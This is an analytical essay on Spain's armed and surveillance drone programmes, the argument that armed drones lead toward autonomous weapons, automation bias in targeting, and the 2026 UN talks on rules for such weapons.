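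They counted more than 50 companies in Spain developing drone products. The most important was EADS, which later became Airbus. They also pointed to Pedro Morenés, who said in 2008 that Spain had joined the drone business too late to play the part he would have liked, but would try to help develop the ground stations. Five years later, when Morenés was defence minister, the Navy held a conference on naval drones attended by executives from Lockheed Martin, Navantia and other companies.

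The figure of 50 shows how widely the business had spread, but we can learn little from it about weapons. Report 23 describes 12 of the main companies, which made surveillance drones, parachutes, batteries, launchers, autopilots and targets for military exercises. It doesn't list any of them as making a drone that fires weapons. A company that makes drone parachutes can do well selling them for mapping or firefighting drones, so it has no particular reason to want drones to carry missiles.

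The industrial argument does not explain the Reaper well. It is the only one of the three aircraft for which Spain has bought weapons, yet it is American-made and Spanish companies have less at stake in it than in the other two. If Spanish industrial pressure were the main reason for arming drones, we would expect Spain to arm SIRTAP first. The armed forces seem to have wanted the missiles for their own reasons.

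France left the Eurodrone programme even though one of its largest defence companies had a major role, so industrial interests don't make withdrawal impossible. But a country that stays may have to pay more when another leaves, as Germany is finding. Spain has also authorised a large loan to Airbus for the programme, so it now has financial reasons to continue whether or not it needs the aircraft. This is close to what Calvo and colleagues feared.

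SIRTAP supports them more clearly. Airbus, the contractor, made the only bid recorded in the award notice. It already offers an armed configuration and wants to sell the aircraft abroad. In Aviacionline's *El Ministerio de Defensa español elige al SIRTAP de Airbus*, Jean-Brice Dumont, the head of military air systems at Airbus Defence and Space, predicted that the aircraft would play a crucial role in the international market because its parts are free of US arms export rules. That would remove the US government's veto over sales, although Spain would still decide whether to license them.

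SIRTAP's export prospects are uncertain. Colombia signed a memorandum with Spain in 2019 and was expected to take 18 aircraft, but the two countries' plan to develop the drone together failed, according to European Security & Defence (2025). Colombia could still become a customer.

### From observation to attack

Calvo and colleagues describe how the United States came to use drones for attacks after using them for reconnaissance for most of the twentieth century. During the 1999 Kosovo campaign, planners began to see the value of fitting drones with missiles, and armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan by October 2001.

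The Spanish Reaper is following the same path more slowly. Eight years passed between the decision to buy an unarmed aircraft and the approval of its missiles. The kit for attaching weapons suggests that the option to arm it was open from the first delivery. Adding missiles was also cheap because Spain already had the aircraft, ground stations and crews. The Hellfire contract was worth about 8% of the original Reaper budget. A parliament that approves an expensive surveillance drone may therefore be unintentionally making most of the decision about an armed one.

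But Spain has left some surveillance drones unarmed, including the Army's Searchers and the Navy's ScanEagles, which are both much smaller than the Reaper. Surveillance drones seem more likely to be armed when they already have room for missiles and other countries have shown how to fit them. By those criteria, the Eurodrone is a stronger candidate than SIRTAP, even though the reports of an armed version are about SIRTAP.

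### The government's reasons

In 2015 the ministry justified acquiring the Reaper by saying that operations now required such equipment. The Sea Guardian mission is a good example of such an operation, because watching a large area of sea for many hours with a crewed aircraft is tiring and expensive. That supports owning drones for surveillance, but it isn't a reason to arm them.

The argument about protecting troops is stronger. A drone watching over a patrol can fire as soon as the patrol comes under attack, so the troops don't have to wait for a jet. Torres Fernández del Campo and Rodríguez Moreno add that armed drones keep pilots out of danger, and that their crews need less training than attack helicopter pilots. They also admit that a pilot on the scene understands it better, and that the radio link to the ground station is a critical weakness.

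The centre's legal objection concerns the targeted killing of suspects outside a war, so it would mostly not apply to drones supporting troops in battle. The objection that drones make war free of risk for the attacker is also weaker here, because the attacker has soldiers on the ground. However, the reason the cabinet gave in 2023 does not limit the missiles to that use. The colonel's later argument about deterrence is broader still, and four Reapers seem unlikely to add much to the deterrence Spain's fighter jets already provide against another European power.

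The ministry makes its industrial case mainly for SIRTAP. According to its magazine, the programme has 68 Spanish suppliers and about 70% of the work will be Spanish, a share the ministry wants to raise. Replacing the Searchers with SIRTAP would also reduce Spain's reliance on Israel. Report 23 lists Spain among the countries to which Israel exported drones directly. Someone who objects to those purchases has some reason to welcome SIRTAP, but also has a reason to oppose it if they share the centre's worry about a growing Spanish arms industry.

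None of this supports arming the Reaper. Both the aircraft and its missiles are American, so Spain will rely on the United States for its first large armed drones.

### The lessons of Ukraine

The Army draws different lessons from the war in Ukraine, mostly about small, cheap drones. In April 2026 about 30 companies and research centres brought equipment to a training area in Almería, where soldiers from the Legion, an elite Army force, helped test it. Colonel Alberto Quero, who runs the Army's Future Force Centre, said newer lessons had already replaced those from six months earlier. He liked working with small Spanish companies because they could change their products quickly, according to Revista Española de Defensa's *Probando el futuro* (2026).

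The soldiers tried the Q-SLAM 40, an anti-tank loitering munition, or "kamikaze drone", made by the Spanish company Arquimea. The legionnaire flying it said strong winds made it hard to handle, and the Army passed this on to Arquimea. Another officer said that many of the weapons tested were not in service and other departments would decide whether to buy them. By November the Legion had its own workshop for making drones, according to El Español's *La revolución no tripulada de la Legión* (2026).

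These trials fit the centre's industrial argument better than the Reaper does, because they involve Spanish companies developing attack drones directly with the Army. They also make the large programmes look less relevant to the war the Army is studying. A Eurodrone will cost many millions and depend on its link to a ground station, while a Q-SLAM 40 costs around 30,000 euros. Spain could buy more than 400 Q-SLAM 40s for the value of the Hellfire contract.

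## Do armed drones lead to autonomous weapons?

Centre Delàs has argued since 2019 that armed drones are a step towards weapons that choose their own targets. It made this case in Report 39. Three of the report's four authors, Rodríguez, Font and Brunet, cite it in later articles on the subject, from which its argument can be reconstructed.

The plainest statement of the idea predates Report 39. In *Nuevas formas de guerra y de control de la población*, Font (2014) called drones "the first link" in a new generation of weapons, lethal autonomous robots. She wrote that prototypes were doing more and more of their work independently but still needed a person to supervise them and decide when to fire, and that the next generation would not. Font signed the article as director of ICIP, so it isn't strictly a position of the centre.

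### What a machine can take over

Flying is the easiest task to automate. Font wrote in 2014 that a Reaper could take off, land and reach a destination by itself, so the operator could programme an area to patrol and attend to the rest of the mission. Calvo and colleagues wrote that same year that a local crew handled take-off and landing, so Font may have been describing what the aircraft could do rather than how air forces used it. Brunet, in *Componentes tecnológicos de la nueva militarización*, points out that civilian rescue and fire-spotting drones carry the same kind of autopilot and positioning equipment.

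Next, the machine has to detect that something is there. The sentry turrets in South Korea and Israel usually use height, body shape and speed to tell a person from an animal.

Identifying what the sensors have picked up is much harder. In ICIP's magazine in 2014, the roboticist Noel Sharkey and Maya Brehm, a consultant to the British organisation Article 36, described the methods armies then used. Software that recognised outlines could find a tank in a flat desert, but among trees it struggled to tell a tank from a truck. Thermal cameras had trouble distinguishing a tank from a school bus. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but Font's examples require more than recognition. A machine would have to tell a Pashtun shepherd with a Kalashnikov from a Taliban fighter with the same rifle, and notice when a wounded fighter wants to surrender.

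An autonomous weapon also selects its target. Font explains that its software compares what the sensors detect with a "target profile", such as the shape of a vehicle or certain characteristics of a person, and the weapon attacks when something matches. The person who switches it on has therefore approved a description, not a particular target. Suppose a commander sends such a weapon to search a valley for rocket launchers. It will attack the first vehicle that fits the profile, wherever and whenever it appears, and the commander can't know in advance whether that will be a rocket launcher or a lorry carrying pipes.

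A commander knows more about what an autonomous weapon will strike when the target profile is narrow, the area is small and the flight is short. The CIA's signature strikes also targeted people who matched a description, but analysts did the matching and could have had doubts about a particular case.

Once someone has picked a target, following it is routine. Brunet says that remotely piloted drones usually track automatically after the operator has identified the target. What remains is the decision to fire, which people and software can share in several ways. Sharkey and Brehm distinguished five:

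| What the software does | What the person does | Sharkey and Brehm's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to carry out the attack | Selects the target and starts the attack | Acceptable if the person understands the situation and has time to think |
| Suggests several targets | Chooses one | Possibly acceptable, on the same conditions |
| Selects a target | Must approve it before the attack | Unacceptable |
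| Selects a target | Has a limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable |
| Selects a target and attacks | Nothing | Cannot comply with international law |

They rejected approval and veto because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer proposes and overlook evidence against it. Brunet's articles distinguish less carefully between approval and veto. In 2022 he described "on the loop" drones as proposing a target that the operator could accept or reject within a limited time. In *Science, new technologies and armed conflict*, Brunet (2025) uses the same term in one place for systems that cannot attack without an operator's approval, and in another for systems that attack unless an operator stops them, even if the operator's screen has frozen.

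Brunet makes a more useful distinction between a weapon built to attack on its own and one actually used that way. His example is the Israeli Harop, a drone that can run in controlled or autonomous mode, depending on which software is active. An outside observer couldn't tell which mode it was in by looking at the aircraft.

### Why armies might drop the human decision

The argument starts from the fact that remote control already separates the operator from the target, which was also the basis of Report 23's objection to distance. But an operator in Nevada still chooses the target. Distance may make it easier to give up that choice, though it isn't a reason to do so.

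Unreliable communications are a better reason to think that armed drones lead to autonomous weapons. Rodríguez Álvarez (2022) observes in *La sociedad civil ante el desafío del armamento letal autónomo* that links fail with submarines at certain depths and can't keep up with hypersonic weapons. For drones, the main problem is jamming, as the war in Ukraine has shown. Some drones there lock on to a target that the pilot has chosen and steer themselves over the last stretch, so they can still hit it if the signal drops. But jamming doesn't always push an army towards autonomy, because both armies have also flown drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them. Radio jamming doesn't affect the cable, and the pilot stays in control to the end.

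Operators also cost money, and their number is limited. A single Reaper needs two. Brunet describes swarms of dozens, hundreds or even thousands of small drones that coordinate among themselves, and no army could give each drone a crew. Someone could still approve the swarm's targets, but the more targets it finds, the less time that person has for each.

Every task a machine takes over also saves time. Sharkey and Brehm noted that automatic guns for shooting down missiles and shells detect, assess and respond within seconds, leaving the operator little to do except switch them on or off. Those guns fire at objects, and armies had mostly placed them where there were few civilians. Brunet expects this pressure to save time to spread until fighting moves faster than people can follow.

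The strongest recent evidence about speed comes from Gaza, although it doesn't involve drones choosing their own targets. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. At that rate, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. In 2025 Brunet blamed automation bias for many of the civilian deaths.

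Lavender produced names, and people ordered the strikes, but the Israeli army left them almost no time to decide. This fits Sharkey and Brehm's warning about approval better than the prediction that armies will remove people altogether.

The prediction is still unconfirmed. Font told Xarxanet she was almost certain that autonomous armed drones had been used in Ukraine, but added that she had no fieldwork on it. Brunet quotes Zeng Yi, an executive at a large Chinese arms company, who said in 2018 that lethal autonomous weapons would be common by 2025 and that nobody would fight on future battlefields. In 2025, however, hundreds of thousands of soldiers were still fighting in Ukraine.

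Armies also have reasons to keep people involved. Rodríguez Álvarez recounts how American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. He uses the case to show the danger of automation bias, since the aircraft were shot down even though operators were supervising the system. But an air force that has lost its own pilots this way has a selfish reason to want better human control.

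### Errors that nobody can explain

Brunet objects to deep learning on technical grounds. He argues, as Font does, that nobody can trace its mistakes. In his 2025 article, he writes that such systems don't understand their surroundings and inherit biases from their data, so some errors are inevitable. He accepts the technology for machine translation, where a person can correct the output, but a mistake in an attack may be impossible to correct.

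He also objects as a scientist to the secrecy of weapons research. Science depends on open disclosure, so he considers "military science" a contradiction in terms. This is mostly an argument about the word "science", since secret research can still produce true results. The practical problem is that outsiders have to trust an army's own tests of its targeting software. A hospital can publish how often its diagnostic software misses a tumour, but an army is unlikely to publish how often its targeting software mistakes a civilian for a fighter.

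These objections would be much weaker if the machines became reliable enough, but Brunet's appeal to human dignity would still apply. He cites the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who called machines with the power to kill people morally repugnant. On this view, it would be wrong to let a machine decide whether someone dies even if it never made a mistake.

### Could machines choose better?

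Supporters of autonomous weapons answer that people choose badly too. In Font's fair summary of their case, soldiers kill out of fear, anger or revenge, and some rape and torture. A machine has none of these motives, doesn't need to protect itself, and can process more information faster than a person. In ICIP's magazine, Miriam Struyk and Merel Ekelhof of the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi reported that Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, believed machines could be as good as people at distinguishing civilians from combatants within 20 years, or by about 2034. Struyk and Ekelhof thought this very unlikely.

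Font replies that emotions also restrain people. She imagines a child holding a gun. Shooting the child might be lawful, and a machine might do it, but a soldier might think of their own child and try to capture this one instead. It's a good example of what mercy can add to the law, but it isn't evidence of how often soldiers show mercy, or whether they do so more often than they shoot someone out of panic.

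Her article is also inconsistent about how reliable the machines are. She first explains that they have an error rate that nobody can remove, but later writes that humans are fallible and "these machines are not". Her argument depends on the first claim. Even if that claim is true, the machine's errors should be compared with those of the people it would replace, working under the same conditions. We can't tell whether Lavender, with a 10% error rate, made targeting worse without knowing how often human analysts had been wrong.

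Font argues that a commander who couldn't know whom an autonomous weapon would attack can't fairly be held responsible, except in cases of provable recklessness, so nobody would be punished. But the political scientist Pere Vilanova, writing in ICIP's magazine, thought there would always be a person to hold responsible, because someone writes the software and someone decides to use it. He suspected that talk of self-directing drones was attractive because it promised an escape from criminal liability.

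Vilanova is right that a person always makes the decision to deploy. But criminal liability usually depends on what that person intended or foresaw, and a vague target profile lets a commander say that they foresaw nothing in particular. A law that held commanders responsible for any foreseeable kind of mistake would close some of this gap in accountability without banning the weapon.

### ICIP's warning about fear of robots

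In the same issue, ICIP's president, Rafael Grasa, warned campaigners against catastrophism and against building campaigns around "robotisation" or fear of technology. He said autonomous robots were a long way off and the important point was that drones under human command were already killing people. Ten months later, his institute's director called those drones the first link to autonomous robots.

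Grasa's technical reasoning has not held up. He pointed out that no drone would soon pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince someone in conversation that it is human, but a weapon can recognise the outline of a truck without being able to converse. Vilanova was also too confident when he said he couldn't see drones choosing their own targets in any plausible future.

But Grasa's advice about priorities still makes sense. A campaign that concentrates on future weapons can leave the impression that today's are acceptable. Human operators controlled the drones in all the Pakistan strikes that the centre condemned, and those strikes still killed people on thin evidence.

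Sharkey and Brehm, who supported the campaign against killer robots, said it sought only to prevent the automation of the decision to kill, not to ban autonomous vehicles or robots in general. This position avoids much of Grasa's criticism. Under it, the campaign would not object to an aircraft that could land itself, follow a route and even avoid a storm.

### Spain's three aircraft

By that test, the Reaper isn't an autonomous weapon. It can automate much of its flight and may follow a target on its own, but its crew selects the target and decides whether to fire. Brunet's 2025 table of military robots lists it among the aircraft that operators control in real time. The Hellfire missiles Spain has bought don't make it autonomous.

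Rodríguez Álvarez classifies the Reaper differently from Brunet, a fellow author of Report 39. He cites a 2018 Red Cross count of about 130 autonomous weapon systems, and other counts of up to 300, and says they would include semi-autonomous ones such as the Reaper. If so, the totals are a poor guide to how many weapons can choose whom to kill. The disagreement also shows how easily "autonomy" can be stretched to cover any drone with an autopilot.

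Brunet's table includes neither the Eurodrone nor SIRTAP. Their developers describe both as remotely piloted systems, which implies a human pilot but leaves unclear how much of the searching and identifying the software will do. Both are still in development and unarmed, so nobody yet has to decide whether to fire.

The software could still matter if Spain's future aircraft stay unarmed. The Center for the Study of the Drone (2020), a research group at Bard College in New York, argued that unarmed drones can make strikes more lethal and enable strikes that would otherwise be too dangerous or even impossible. Both of Spain's aircraft are meant to find targets for others. If their software labelled a vehicle as hostile, a human crew elsewhere could attack it on the basis of that label.

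Brunet names two Spanish systems with what he calls decreased human control: Wasper-1, a drone swarm, and Antecursor Hydra, a swarm that loiters over an area. They are closer to his concerns than the Reaper is. If Spain acquires autonomous weapons, they may well develop mainly from small attack drones like these rather than from the large aircraft.

### What would a treaty cover?

The centre wants a ban on autonomous weapons. Font calls for a legally binding instrument against their development and use. Brunet would also ban robotic space weapons and uncrewed systems with nuclear weapons, as a step towards worldwide demilitarisation. Rodríguez Álvarez, who wrote as the Spanish coordinator of Stop Killer Robots, goes further and would prohibit weapons from using any algorithm that isn't "100%" reliable. No algorithm that interprets camera images could meet that standard, so his ban might cover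 the Reaper's automatic tracking and many guided missiles.

Spain's government has supported a narrower proposal. In July 2022 it joined six other European countries, including France and Germany, in a paper for the UN talks. They proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other weapons with autonomous functions. This contradicts Font's remark to Xarxanet that none of the industrialised countries developing the technology favoured limits. But the proposed ban would require those countries to give up little, because few armies want a weapon completely outside their control.

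Governments discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons before agreeing, on 21 November 2026, to start drafting rules. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus. More than 100 states wanted new law, and a group of seven, including Austria, Belgium and Ireland but not Spain, pressed to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying the Guardian's reporting, says that after Russian objections and an all-night session, the conference settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker text to American opposition.

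The experts have two years to write it, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Any country that opposes binding rules can keep blocking them during that time. Foulkes reports in *Killer robots* (2026) that humanitarian groups already warn military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy.

Even a binding treaty would probably not restrict remotely piloted armed drones, since a person chooses their targets, but it could if it defined human control strictly. Sharkey and Brehm would require the operator to know the situation around the target, have time to consider the likely effects, and be able to call off the attack. A Reaper crew watching a house for hours might meet those conditions, while a crew using the same aircraft to hit an address from a computer-generated list might not.

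A treaty without such conditions could make armed drones easier to defend, because a government could point to the pilot as proof that it was obeying the rules. The American strike that killed Qasem Soleimani in 2020, which Font called an extrajudicial execution, would not have violated a ban on autonomous weapons, because people had chosen Soleimani by name.
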